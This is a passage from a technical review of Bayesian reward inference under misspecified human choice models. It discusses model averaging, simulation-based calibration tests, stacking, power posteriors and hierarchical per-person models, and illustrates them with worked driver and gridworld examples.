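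Adding a third candidate with one-step foresight and Boltzmann noise would also solve the problem. It predicts the immediate choices as well as the full-foresight model does, so those choices no longer distinguish between the leading candidates. The fixed-error model gets negligible weight, the other two get weights of 1/3 and 2/3, and the probability of r = 3 returns to 1/3. An analyst who is unsure about both noise and foresight should therefore include every combination of noise model and foresight model, even though each further uncertain assumption multiplies the number of candidates.

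### A best-fitting reward with a doubtful sign

In the two-roads example, some candidate set contains the right answer, but sometimes an entire family of models lacks it. An example is the Bradley–Terry model, the usual model of comparisons between language-model responses, which gives each response a single score and applies the Boltzmann formula to the difference between two responses' scores.

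*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) examines what happens when people's preferences don't fit this form. Sycophancy here means agreeing with a user's false belief. The paper constructs an example with four responses to one prompt. Responses a and b agree with the user, while c and d correct the mistake. The language model produces the four responses 10%, 50%, 30% and 10% of the time, and these frequencies also determine how often each comparison appears in the data. The last column follows from the rewards obtained by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to unlimited data.

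| Comparison | Chance that people prefer the first | Chance under the fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| a or b | 49% | 43% |
| a or c | 41% | 40% |
| a or d | 13% | 50% |
| b or c | 36% | 47% |
| b or d | 98% | 58% |
| c or d | 6% | 60% |

People prefer b to d, d to c, and c to b. No set of scores can represent this cycle. The fitted model gives c the highest reward and d the lowest, although people prefer d to c 94% of the time.

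Shapira and colleagues summarise the bias towards agreement by averaging the log odds over all comparisons between an agreeing and a correcting response. The average is +0.316, which favours agreement. The fitted rewards, however, favour correction, with agreeing responses scoring 0.066 less than correcting ones on average. A system that relied on the fitted rewards would infer that people slightly prefer correction.

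Whether this sign is wrong depends on how we measure what people prefer. The average log odds are positive mainly because of one lopsided result, b's 98% against d. If we count wins instead, the agreeing response wins only 48% of these comparisons, which matches the sign of the fitted rewards, so the example doesn't show that Bradley–Terry reverses what a majority wants. When a model can't fit the preferences, its best-fitting reward depends on how the fitting procedure trades off errors, and a different reasonable summary of the same preferences can have the opposite sign. Averaging over more models that give each response a single score wouldn't change this.

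They also prove that if all the true and fitted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ, and the fitted probabilities are off by ε on average, the average difference in reward can fall short of the average log odds by at most ε/[δ(1 − δ)]. With probabilities between 10% and 90% and an average error of 1 percentage point, this limit is 0.11. In the four-response example it is nearly 9, because some probabilities are extreme and the fit is poor. A small misfit is therefore much less worrying when preferences are moderate than when people nearly always agree.

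### Errors that every candidate shares

If every choice model gives the true reward a probability below one in a million, so does the averaged posterior, whatever the weights, because an average can't fall outside the range of the values averaged. An assumption that all the candidates share is therefore as dangerous as in a single model, and the agreement between them can make it look well supported.

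#### The options a person considered

Every choice model needs a list of the options the person had. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because they don't notice a cheaper, larger pack in dull packaging. A robot that assumes they saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

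Suppose the shopper does this ten times, and the robot compares two hypotheses: the dull pack is worth 2 more to the shopper, or it is worth 2 less. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, the purchases favour the second hypothesis by a factor of nearly 500 million. Under a fixed-error model with mistakes on 10% of choices, the factor is about 3.5 billion. The two models make different assumptions about how people make mistakes, but under both, the shopper's oversight leaves the robot nearly certain of a false preference.

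Freedman and colleagues simulated errors like this in small gridworlds with a goal and patches of lava. The simulated person picked the best route from one set, while the robot assumed they had picked from another. The median effect on the robot's performance was zero for every kind of error they tested, because the change in its beliefs was often too small to change its behaviour. Some kinds of error also averaged out. If one set contains the other and both include the best route, swapping the person's set with the one the robot assumes reverses the effect, so the harmful and helpful cases cancel when they are equally likely.

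The serious losses occurred when the person's set and the robot's set each contained routes that the other lacked, and the best route was missing from the person's set. The average loss was then about 2.1 units of reward, and the largest was 24.7. For the two most similar kinds of error, the largest loss was 1.6 or less. In the worst case, the person picks the better of two bad routes, but that route is the worst in the robot's set. The robot then treats the choice as a deliberate preference and learns roughly the opposite of what the person wants.

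These simulations covered only demonstrations by people who choose perfectly from what they see. But the mistake would affect most of the candidate models of demonstrations, since Boltzmann, LESS and the fixed-error model all compare what a person did with a list the analyst supplies.

#### Beliefs about how the world works

Most candidates also assume that the person knows what their actions will lead to. Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026), in *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, tested this assumption in a randomised trial with 211 people. Participants first formed an understanding of how movement worked in a gridworld, which the researchers then changed with written instructions. Their beliefs influenced three forms of feedback: comparisons between behaviours, corrections to a robot's path, and decisions to switch the robot off.

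Because the trial varied beliefs at random, the differences are hard to attribute to what participants wanted. The trial also suggests that collecting several types of feedback is no protection. If a person wrongly believes that a bridge is closed, they may prefer the long way round, steer the robot away from the bridge and switch it off as it approaches. A system that assumes they know the bridge is open will infer from all three types of feedback that they dislike the bridge.

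#### A person who is still learning

All the candidates so far assume that a person's way of choosing stays fixed. Suppose the driver takes road A on the first eight trips because they have never tried road B, then tries B on the ninth and takes it again on the tenth. The full-foresight and one-step models both multiply the probabilities of the individual trips, so the order of the trips doesn't affect the result. The averaged probability of r = 3 is 1/3, the same as if the two trips on road B had come at random. An observer who considered learning would take the switch as a sign that road B turned out well.

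*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* gives some guarantees for this situation. If the person's average shortfall shrinks to zero over time, a system can assume that their latest action is the best one. Its total loss will then exceed the person's by at most the loss from a single choice. Here, the most recent behaviour is a better guide than the overall frequencies that the candidates use.

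Such a person's behaviour doesn't reveal the sizes of the rewards, whereas the behaviour of a learner who approaches Boltzmann behaviour does, provided the analyst knows β and fixes the total of all the rewards.

An analyst can address any one of these errors by adding a candidate that doesn't make it. The bootstrapped-return model, for instance, allows for false beliefs about what happens after a segment ends. But each addition brings new parameters, and the analyst can only add candidates for errors they have thought of.

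### Warning signs

Several checks can show that a high weight isn't good evidence about the reward:

- The lead is small compared with its own variability. The analyst can calculate the leading model's gain on each choice, add up the gains for each person, and see how much the totals vary. For instance, regret's lead of about 90 nats in the delivery study came from only 50 people, so the variation between people matters more than the number of preferences.
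- A different model wins when the analyst resamples the people, or leaves out one person or one task.
- The leading model predicts frequencies that differ from the observed ones by more than sampling error. The check should cover each type of choice separately, because errors in opposite directions can cancel in the total.
- The lead comes from choices that have little to do with the reward in question. For the short-sighted driver, the immediate choices contributed 9 nats in favour of the Boltzmann model and the ten trips 0.8 nats against it. An analyst who reported the two figures separately would see that the trips themselves gave no reason to assume foresight.
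- The same model needs different parameters in different tasks. Fitted to the short-sighted driver's immediate choices, the Boltzmann model gives β = 1. Fitted to choices between nothing and a known 2 later, it gives β = 0.
- The person's choices change over time while the options stay the same, which suggests learning or a change of mind.
- The inferred reward conflicts with something the analyst knows from elsewhere. If the driver says they would love to reach the place at the end of road B, a probability of 1 in 7,000 that they value it is a reason to doubt the candidates before doubting the driver.

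## Testing whether the averaged posterior is calibrated

Checks on the weights can reveal a problem, but they don't measure how often the averaged posterior is right about the reward. To measure that, an analyst needs demonstrators whose rewards are known, and usually has to simulate them because researchers don't have access to a real person's true reward. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) starts with simulated demonstrators for the same reason.

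### The protocol

A 90% credible set is the smallest set of rewards whose posterior probabilities add up to at least 90%. If the averaged posterior is calibrated, these sets should contain the true reward about 90% of the time.

1. Draw a choice model from the prior p(M), then draw θ and the model's own parameters from their priors.
2. Simulate this person's choices, with the same tasks and the same number of choices as in the real study.
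3. Compute the averaged posterior with the code that will analyse the real choices.
4. Record whether the credible set contains the true θ, and record the log loss, −ln p(θ | D), at the true θ.
5. Repeat for about 1,000 people, which gives the coverage rate a standard error of about 1 percentage point.
6. Run the test again with people who follow a choice model that is not among the candidates. Draw their rewards from the same prior, and leave the average as it was.

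We can call steps 1 to 5 the matched test and step 6 the left-out test.

The log loss is necessary because a useless posterior can have perfect coverage. A program that ignored the choices and returned the prior would produce 90% sets that contain the true reward 90% of the time. Its log loss would show that it had learned nothing, because it would be no lower than the prior's. With 64 equally likely rewards, for example, the prior's log loss is ln 64, or 4.16 nats.

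Chan and colleagues note that when the model is correct, the average log loss equals the average entropy of the posterior. The posterior is overconfident if the log loss is well above the entropy, and more uncertain than it needs to be if the log loss is well below it.

When θ has only a few possible values, a 90% set can hold much more than 90% of the probability. In the two-roads example, a posterior of 1/3 and 2/3 gives a 90% set that contains both rewards, so it always contains the true one. In such cases, the analyst should compare the coverage with the probability the sets hold rather than with 90%.

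Testing with a single true reward isn't enough because, as *Bayesian Workflow* (2020) explains, Bayesian inference is generally calibrated only on average over the prior. If an analyst simulates only one-step drivers with r = 3, every driver who takes road A on 8 of 10 trips has r = 3, yet correct code still gives r = 3 a probability of 1/3 for those drivers.

The protocol takes a lot of computation because the analyst must compute a complete average for every simulated person. If the tasks stay the same and the analyst enumerates rewards on a grid, one set of planning solutions can be reused for all 1,000 people, since Q* depends on the reward and not on the choices.

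### Finding errors in the computation

If the reward is a single number, the matched test can also show what kind of error the code makes. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, rank each true value among draws from its posterior. With 99 independent draws, the number of draws below the true value should be equally likely to be anything from 0 to 99. A histogram of these ranks over all the simulated people should therefore be flat, and departures from flatness have different causes:

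- A U shape means that the posteriors are too narrow, so the true value falls near or beyond their ends too often.
- A hump in the middle means that they are too wide.
- A slope towards high ranks means that the posteriors are too low, and a slope towards low ranks means that they are too high.

Successive draws from a random walk through the posterior are correlated, which can produce false spikes at both ends of the histogram. The usual remedy is to keep only some of the draws, for example every tenth, so that those left are nearly independent.

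*Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2022) extends the method in two ways that help with model averaging. It breaks ties at random, so the method can test a discrete unknown such as the model label or the planning horizon. It also ranks quantities that depend on the data, and recommends the likelihood in particular. If the code ignores the choices and returns the prior, the true parameters will usually give the choices a higher likelihood than most of the draws do, so the histogram of likelihood ranks will slope.

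The model weights should be tested separately. *Workflow Techniques for the Robust Use of Bayes Factors* (2021) compares each model's average weight over the simulated data sets with its prior probability, since the two should be equal. This detects weights that favour one model overall, but it can miss overconfidence. Suppose the correct weight of the Boltzmann model is 0.7 for half of the data sets and 0.3 for the other half, but the code reports 0.99 and 0.01. The average is still 0.5, which equals the prior probability, so the comparison misses the error. *How accurate are Bayes factor-based null hypothesis tests?* (2024) describes a stricter requirement, that a model with weight q should be the true one in a fraction q of cases. The code fails this test because a model with a weight of 0.99 is the true one only 70% of the time.

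Code that works for most simulated people may still fail on the real data, for instance because the real choices produce a posterior with several peaks. *Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) draws the simulated parameters from the posterior given the real choices instead of from the prior, so the test concentrates on the rewards and models that matter for the real analysis.

### Why the average needs a left-out model

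The matched test works because of an identity that holds for any set of candidates:

p(θ) p(D | θ) = p(D) p(θ | D)

The left side describes how the simulation creates a person and their choices. The right side implies that, among simulated people with the same record D, the true rewards follow the posterior exactly. This would hold even if the candidate models were absurd. For example, an analyst who assumed that everyone prefers the worse option, and simulated such people, would pass the matched test.

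Talts and colleagues therefore say that their check covers only the computational side of an analysis. Modrák and colleagues warn that it can't detect a difference between the model and the process that produced the real data. But averaging is meant to hedge against not knowing how people choose. To test that hedge, the analyst has to simulate people who choose in a way that none of the averaged models describes.

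For example, suppose 1,000 drivers have r = 3, another 1,000 have r = 0, and all of them look ahead on a random half of their trips. Those with r = 3 take road A 43% of the time, and those with r = 0 take it 73% of the time. About 282 drivers will take road A on exactly 8 of 10 trips, and 16 of these will have r = 3. That is about 6%, but the average of the Boltzmann and one-step models gives r = 3 a probability of 33%.

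The averaged posterior is not calibrated for these drivers, but it is still useful. Its mean log loss is 0.44 nats, compared with 0.69 for the prior and 0.68 for the Boltzmann model alone. The Boltzmann model is right about most of these drivers, but it puts so much probability on r = 0 that its losses on the 16 exceptions nearly cancel its gains on the rest. The averaged posterior's log loss is below its entropy of 0.64 nats, so it is too uncertain.

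An easy way to test the average on people whose choice model it lacks is to remove each candidate in turn and simulate people from the removed model. This needs no new choice models, but it covers only errors the analyst has already thought of. It also helps to simulate people from at least one new model that breaks something all the candidates assume, such as that people know where the roads lead.

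### Reading a coverage table

This table uses invented figures to show what the results might look like with 64 equally likely rewards, 1,000 simulated people of each type, and an average over the Boltzmann and one-step models.

| Simulated people | Coverage of 90% sets, average | Coverage, Boltzmann alone | Log loss, average | Log loss, Boltzmann alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | 93% | 90% | 1.9 | 1.8 |
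| One step ahead | 87% | 30% | 2.7 | 7.4 |
| Both of the above, in equal numbers | 90% | 60% | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| Left out: discount later rewards | 79% | 44% | 3.2 | 5.9 |
| Left out: false beliefs about the roads | 41% | 38% | 6.3 | 6.8 |

The third row is the matched test. The averaged posterior's 90% coverage there gives no sign of a computing error, whereas 85% would. Coverage in the separate rows for Boltzmann and one-step people doesn't have to be 90%, because the guarantee applies only to the mixture that the prior describes.

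For people who discount later rewards, the averaged posterior has lower coverage than it should, but it does far better than the Boltzmann model alone and improves on the prior's log loss of 4.16 nats. For people with false beliefs, averaging makes little difference because both candidate models assume correct beliefs. The log loss of 6.3 nats is worse than the prior's, so a system would do better to ignore these people's choices and use the prior.

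Widening the credible sets would help in only some of these cases. *Calibrating general posterior credible regions* (2015) adjusts the spread of a posterior until its regions reach the intended coverage. This can correct a posterior that is centred in the right place but has the wrong width. If the posterior is centred on the wrong reward, the sets might have to include almost every reward to reach 90% coverage.

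A simple inequality shows when the hedge can work. The averaged probability of the true reward is at least w_M × p(θ | D, M) for any candidate M with weight w_M, so

log loss of the average ≤ log loss of model M + ln(1/w_M).

If a good candidate has a weight of 1/2, the average's log score is at most 0.69 nats worse than that candidate's. With a weight of 0.0003, which the one-step fixed-error model had after the 100 immediate choices, the gap could be as large as 8.1 nats. Weights tend to concentrate as data accumulate, so an average that hedges well after 10 choices may not do so after 1,000. The left-out test should therefore use the same number of choices as the real study.

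### Why good predictions don't certify the reward

Analysts can use real choices to check whether the candidate models describe behaviour well, though they can't directly test whether the inferred reward is right. In a posterior predictive check, the analyst draws a model and its parameters from the averaged posterior, simulates a data set of the same size as the real one, and computes a summary of it. The analyst repeats this many times and compares the simulated summaries with the summary of the real data.

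The result of the check depends on which summary of the choices it uses. For example, the driver chose road A on the first eight trips and road B on the last two. The candidate models predict the total of eight well, so a check on totals shows no problem. Checking the number of switches between roads reveals more. Eight trips on A and two on B can occur in 45 orders, all equally likely under the candidate models, and only 2 of them have a single switch. This is some evidence that the driver was learning.

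Researchers also test whether predicted choice probabilities are calibrated. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) sorts predicted preferences into ten groups by probability and compares each group's predictions with the outcomes. This useful check doesn't require knowing the true reward. But a system that mistakes a one-step driver with r = 3 for a Boltzmann driver with r = 0 can make perfectly calibrated predictions for every trip and still be wrong about road B.

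Skalse and Abate's worst-case guarantee fails if even one pair of very different rewards produces the same behaviour, one under the assumed model and the other under the true model. They suggest that, if the true reward comes from a known distribution, it may be more relevant to calculate the probability that the inferred reward is far from the true one. The left-out test can estimate that probability for each left-out model.

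### What simulations show about the cost of a wrong model

Bobu and colleagues ran a simple version of the left-out test in their 2020 paper on LESS. In a gridworld with two objects, a robot had to learn whether a person wanted it to stay close to or far from each object. The simulated people followed either LESS or the trajectory-level Boltzmann model, and the robot used either model to infer the reward. With 8 true rewards and 150 random seeds, this gave 1,200 sets of demonstrations for each type of person.

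The true reward had a higher average posterior probability and was more often the most probable reward when the robot's model matched the person (p < 0.001 for both measures and both types of person).

As a measure of uncertainty, average posterior probability penalizes confident errors only lightly. A method that gives the true reward a probability of 0.9 half the time and 0.01 otherwise averages 0.455, which beats a method that always gives it 0.4. The second method does better on log loss, with 0.92 nats against 2.36. Bobu and colleagues describe one case in which Boltzmann inference was confidently right only because the demonstrations in sparse regions happened to point to the true reward. It would have been confidently wrong if the misleading demonstrations had been in sparse regions instead.

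In a further simulation, people judged the similarity of routes partly by two features that the robot didn't know about. LESS did better than Boltzmann even with this incomplete measure of similarity. Bobu and colleagues caution that some missing features could reverse this result.

Chan and colleagues tested a wider range of errors in 20 random decision problems. Each problem had ten states and two actions, and each action led at random to one of two states. Three states had unknown rewards with four possible values each, giving 64 possible reward functions. The simulated people had biases such as optimism, short-sightedness or an exaggerated sense of control over chance events. Chan and colleagues calculated every posterior exactly, so the differences between models weren't caused by approximation.

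In these simulations, treating a biased person as Boltzmann could be worse than keeping the prior. Using the wrong model increased the error by much more than the error varied between biases when the model was right. Part of this increase may come from the high value of β, which Chan and colleagues fixed at 10 for this comparison. Inferring β would probably have made the errors less severe.

In the same simulations, a model with the wrong strength of bias, or the wrong kind of short-sightedness, often beat the Boltzmann model. This is the best evidence that a few rough candidate models can be worth including. However, Chan and colleagues tested each model separately, so the results don't show whether the averaging weights would have favoured the better one.

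*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) compared learning the choice model from data with assuming that people are optimal or Boltzmann-rational. It scored each method by how much true reward a system obtained when it planned with the inferred reward. Learning did better overall, but Chan and colleagues describe the benefit as very limited. This score can miss errors in the inferred reward, because a system can earn the full reward by finding the best location even if it is wrong about the value of everything else.

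### When a small model error means a small reward error

These experiments don't show whether a nearly correct choice model is good enough. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove that such a model can fail badly in the worst case. For any assumed model and any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, they construct a person whose choice probabilities are as close to the model's as we like, for every state and every reward, yet the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half of the largest possible value.

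The construction makes the person slightly more likely to take actions in a tiny interval around each action in the data, but only if they have the true reward. The intervals are so small that the KL divergence hardly changes. But the likelihood depends on the probability density at exactly those actions, so a system that knew about the intervals would infer a completely different reward. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the person's biases would have to match the data.

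They also prove a more encouraging result. If θ* is the true reward and θ̂ is the inferred one, then

E‖θ̂ − θ*‖² ≤ (2/c) D.

D is the average KL divergence between the person's choices and the model's predictions at the true reward, over the states the person visits. The result requires three conditions:

- The system uses maximum likelihood, which picks the single best-fitting reward.
- The true reward is the only one that fits best under the person's actual way of choosing.
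- Both the person's choice probabilities and the model's are strongly log-concave in θ. This means that the log probability of each action, plotted against θ, curves downwards everywhere at a rate of at least c.

With unlimited data, the model's average log loss at the true reward is D above the lowest value any model could achieve, so switching to the best-fitting reward can reduce it by at most D. If the true reward is at distance d from the best fit, the curvature makes its loss at least (c/2)d² higher than the best fit's. So (c/2)d² is at most D, which gives the bound. The limit on the squared error is proportional to D, so reducing D by a factor of four only halves the limit on the error.

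Log-concavity fails if increasing a reward first makes an action less attractive and then more attractive again. Hong and colleagues give an example on a 3 × 3 grid where moving up is optimal when θ is at most 4 or at least 6, but not in between.

The bound can also be too loose to be useful. Hong and colleagues show that when the model assumes the wrong discount factor, D is at most proportional to the error in that factor. But with five actions, rewards of up to 3, and a model that assumes a factor of 0.98 for a person whose factor is 0.97, their formula only shows that D is at most 500 nats. Reward error did shrink along with model error in their simulated gridworlds, and that result is more informative than the formula in such cases.

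Under this result, a good fit doesn't guarantee an accurate reward estimate, because D depends on the model's predictions at the true reward, which the analyst doesn't know. For the one-step driver with r = 3, the Boltzmann model has a D of about 1 nat, but it fits perfectly at r = 0, so the analyst sees zero divergence. This driver also violates the second condition, because their choices don't depend on r.

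### Published coverage tests

No published study appears to have tested the coverage of a full average across choice models in reward learning. The closest work tests a single family of models or a different quantity.

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, infer a reward together with each annotator's rationality, which depends on characteristics such as age or education and can be negative for annotators who tend to prefer worse answers. In simulations, the method's 95% intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time. The simulated annotators came from the same family of models that the method fits, so these simulations don't test calibration when annotators choose in ways outside that family.

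*Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) tested 95% intervals for how well a policy would perform, using 300 simulated data sets per setting. With 10,000 observations, coverage was 97.0% for a fixed policy and 94.3% for a policy that changes with the inferred reward. The standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, so both figures are consistent with 95%. Coverage was somewhat below 95% in smaller samples.

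*Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* applies a similar approach to decisions. It draws rewards from the posterior, calculates how much a proposed policy would lose under each one, and uses the losses to set a high-confidence upper bound. One of its criteria for success is that the bound rarely falls below the true loss. This is a sensible addition to the protocol, because an error in θ matters less if it doesn't affect what the system does. However, the paper's posterior comes from a Boltzmann model alone.

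### Stand-ins for the true reward

Simulations can't show whether any of the simulated people resemble real ones. Chan and colleagues explain that testing with real people is difficult because, if participants report their own reward functions, researchers need a theory of how the reports relate to what people want, and they wouldn't notice a mistake in that theory. There are several partial substitutes for such a test.

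If researchers assign the reward themselves, they can compare the inferred reward with the right answer. Hong and colleagues did this with 10 people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The reward parameter to be inferred was the position of the pad. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The error in the inferred position fell as the assumed model came closer to human behaviour. However, the data came from a program trained to imitate the players, and the assumed model gradually became that same program, which made the test easier.

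Assigning rewards to participants gives a valid test only if they adopt those rewards. Bobu and colleagues point out that participants told to find a short path around an obstacle may also care how close they get to it. The control group in their user study avoided this problem by letting them test each model's predictions without knowing anyone's reward.

The instructions given to participants are a weaker standard for checking the posterior. When Bobu and colleagues asked people to keep a robot arm away from a laptop, the researchers knew the direction of the preference that should be inferred but not its strength. An analyst could use such tasks to test whether the averaged posterior gets the sign right, but not whether its credible sets have the right width.

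A more demanding test would measure the same reward in two ways. The analyst could compute a 90% credible set for each of 200 drivers from their ordinary trips, then offer each driver whatever is at the end of road B without the wait. These probe tasks provide an estimate of r that doesn't depend on the doubtful assumption about foresight.

Any such estimate has errors. If it is wrong for 10% of drivers, independently of whether their credible sets contain the truth, then perfectly calibrated 90% sets will contain the estimate between 81% and 91% of the time. A result of 83% would therefore not show that the averaged posterior is overconfident, but a result of 50% would be strong evidence against either the averaged posterior or the estimate.

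## Choosing other weights and acting on the result

When the averaged posterior fails a calibration test, an analyst can reweight the models, combine them differently, or choose actions that depend less on the weights. The short-sighted driver, who wants what is at the end of road B (r = 3) but looks only one step ahead, is a hard test for all three. The two candidate models are a Boltzmann model with full foresight and a one-step model with a fixed error rate of 21%. After 100 choices between immediate rewards and ten ordinary trips, averaging gives r = 3 a probability of about 1 in 7,000.

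### Stacking

Stacking chooses the weights that make the combined model best at predicting held-out data. *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions* recommends this version, which scores predictions by their log probability:

maximise (1/n) Σ_i ln Σ_M w_M p(y_i | y_−i, M), with w_M ≥ 0 and Σ_M w_M = 1

Here y_i is one choice and y_−i is all the others. Refitting every model once per omitted choice would take too long, so the paper reuses a single set of posterior draws. It weights each draw by the inverse of the omitted choice's probability under that draw. A few draws can have enormous weights, so the method smooths the largest 20% of the weights.

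Stacking prevents the random winners that averaging produces when two models are equally wrong. In the fair coin example, one model gives heads a probability of 0.4 and the other 0.6. Stacking mixes the two predictions for each toss, and an equal mixture gives heads a probability of 0.5. After 1,000 tosses, the stacking weights usually lie between 0.34 and 0.66. For a driver with no preference between two roads, the system would remain uncertain about which is better.

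Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*, found the same contrast on real data. To predict the yearly losses of American counties from hurricanes, floods and wildfires, they had a language model write 250 candidate statistical programs for each hazard. Each hazard had 20 counties for fitting and 10 for testing. Averaging gave a single program a weight of at least 0.998 for every hazard. Stacking, with a penalty for moving far from the averaging weights, divided nearly all the weight between two programs, for example 0.59 and 0.41 for floods. The two methods predicted the test counties about equally well. Bhide and colleagues caution that their results don't establish that the stacking weights recover the true uncertainty.

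In reward learning, a negligible difference in predictive scores can completely change the inferred reward. On the ten original trips, the one-step model's held-out score is better than the Boltzmann model's by a total of 0.0002 nats, so stacking gives it all the weight and the probability of r = 3 rises to 1/2. If the Boltzmann model had been ahead by the same amount, that probability would have fallen to 5 in a million.

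Stacking also helps little with the short-sighted driver. The Boltzmann model predicts both the immediate choices and the trips at the driver's true rates, so stacking favours it too. If the immediate choices occur at exactly those rates, the fixed-error model gets a weight of about 0.006 and r = 3 gets a probability of 0.003. This is 20 times the probability from averaging, but the system is still almost certain of the wrong answer.

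The stacked distribution over rewards is also hard to interpret. Reichelt and colleagues explain that a stacking weight estimates the probability that a new data point comes from a given model, whereas an averaging weight is the probability that the model produced all the data. To apply stacking weights to θ, an analyst can reweight each model's posterior draws so that their weights sum to the model's stacking weight. But each model's draws were computed on the assumption that it produced every choice. The result therefore combines two incompatible assumptions and is not the posterior of any single account of the person.

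### A test on real choices

Huang and Golman (2024), in *The collective wisdom of behavioral game theory*, combined seven models of how people choose in games played once, without feedback. They used three existing data sets, one of 48 people who each played 12 games and two of 147 and 166 people who each played 20. Their method, a close relative of stacking, minimises squared error. It gives more weight to accurate models and less to models whose predictions resemble the others'.

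The combination predicted held-out games better than any single model in all three data sets. The differences were statistically significant except in two comparisons with the dual accumulator model, in which a player gradually builds up a preference by imagining what each side might do. That model was the best single predictor in two of the data sets and received between 46% and 74% of the weight on average.

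The other weights show why we shouldn't read a weight as the probability that its model is true. In one data set, the noisy introspection model predicted worse than random guessing, yet it got a median weight of 0.21 because its errors complemented those of the other models. In the other two data sets, two models made identical predictions and split their weight equally. This is harmless for prediction, but in reward learning it would be an arbitrary decision between two rewards that may differ.

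Huang and Golman knew the payoffs and tested only predicted choices. Their results support using several models of behaviour, but they can't show that the combination would recover an unknown reward. An analyst with several tasks of known reward could test this directly by choosing weights that maximise

Σ_j ln Σ_M w_M p(θ_j | D_j, M)

where θ_j is the known reward in task j and D_j is the person's choices there. This version penalises a model that predicts well but infers the wrong reward. It relies on the same assumptions as the probe tasks.

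### Raising the likelihood to a power

Another option is to make every observation count for less. The power posterior raises the likelihood to an exponent η, called the learning rate:

p_η(θ | D, M) ∝ p(D | θ, M)^η p(θ)

Setting η = 1 gives ordinary Bayesian inference, while η = 0 makes the posterior equal to the prior. Using the same exponent when computing the evidence also makes the model weights less extreme. When each of the commuter's decisions appears twice in the data, η = 1/2 exactly corrects for the duplication, and odds of 8,000 to 1 return to 90 to 1.

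Choosing η is harder when the analyst doesn't know what is wrong with the model. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, studied data in which the best prediction was a flat line at zero. About half of the points lay exactly on the line, and the rest were scattered around it, but the models assumed the same amount of scatter everywhere. Although the simplest model contained the flat line, averaging shifted weight towards increasingly complex models as the data grew. In one example with 100 points and polynomials of up to degree 50, the averaged curve fitted the noise. Setting the exponent η to about 0.4 largely fixed this.

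The weights usually settle on the model with the smallest KL divergence, but in this example they don't. Grünwald and van Ommen trace the failure to mixtures that predict better, in log probability, than any single model in the set. Such a mixture can have an excellent log score but estimate the average outcome poorly. Stacking optimises the log score of a mixture, so it may have the same problem.

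SafeBayes chooses η by testing how well the posterior at each stage predicts the next observation. Giving η a prior and inferring it along with the other unknowns didn't reduce it nearly enough. SafeBayes did much better than ordinary Bayesian inference when the models were wrong and hardly worse when they were right, although these experiments used simulated regression data.

With η = 0.4, the short-sighted driver's immediate choices give the Boltzmann model a lead of 3.6 nats instead of 9. Its final weight falls to 0.95, and the probability of r = 3 rises to about 0.03. More data of the same kind would undo this improvement, because 1,000 immediate choices would produce a lead of 36 nats even at this exponent. A small η also discards good evidence, because it downweights all choices equally, whether or not they mislead.

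### Averaging over resampled data

An analyst can also compute the posterior on many bootstrap data sets and average the results, an approach associated with Huggins and Miller:

p_bag(θ, M | D) = (1/B) Σ_b p(θ, M | D_b)

Each D_b is a bootstrap sample of the same size as D, and B is the number of samples. A model now gets a weight near 1 only if it has the highest weight in nearly all samples.

If we repeatedly draw 37 people with replacement from the 37 in the LESS user study, and treat the control group's figure as exact, the average weight on LESS is 0.74, compared with 0.92 from the original data alone. The lower figure reflects the chance that another 37 people would have favoured the Boltzmann model. For 1,000 tosses of the fair coin, resampling gives one of the two wrong models a weight above 0.99 in about 2% of data sets, compared with 73% for ordinary averaging.

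If the data come from several people, the analyst should resample people, keeping each person's answers together, rather than resample single answers. The method also takes a lot of computation, because 100 bootstrap samples require computing the full average 100 times, although the planning solutions can often be reused.

Resampling only corrects for luck in the sample. The short-sighted driver's immediate choices favour the Boltzmann model in nearly every bootstrap sample, so that model's weight stays at about 0.97 and the probability of r = 3 is only about 0.02.

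### Letting the model differ between people

All the methods so far start from models that each try to explain the whole data set. When the data come from several people, it may be more sensible to let different people follow different models. If D_n is the data from person n, the two assumptions give the data these probabilities:

- one model for everyone: Σ_M p(M) Π_n p(D_n | M)
- a separate model for each person: Π_n Σ_M π_M p(D_n | M)

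In the second formula, π_M is the share of the population that follows model M, which the analyst estimates from the data.

Suppose 100 people each choose ten times between a reward of 1 now and a known reward of 3 later. Thirty are Boltzmann planners with full foresight and 70 look one step ahead. If a single model is used for everyone, the one-step model leads by about 450 nats, and the system treats all 100 people as short-sighted. If each person can have a different model, someone who takes the later reward nine times out of ten has a 99.97% probability of being a planner, even though only 30% of the population are planners. The system can then treat that person's ordinary trips on road A as evidence that r is 0.

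Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they fit models of learning to groups of people. Piray, Dezfouli and colleagues (2019), in *Hierarchical Bayesian inference for concurrent model fitting and comparison for group studies*, estimate the models' parameters, their shares of the population and each person's model together. The probability that person n follows model k is called the responsibility, r_kn. The estimated group average of a parameter is

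a_k = (a_0 + Σ_n r_kn θ_kn) / (1 + Σ_n r_kn)

where a_0 is the prior mean and θ_kn is the parameter estimate for person n under model k. In reward learning, θ_kn could be a person's β. Someone who probably follows another model then has little influence on the group average. Older methods fit each model to the whole group, so people who follow one model distort the parameters of another, which in turn makes the comparison between models less accurate.

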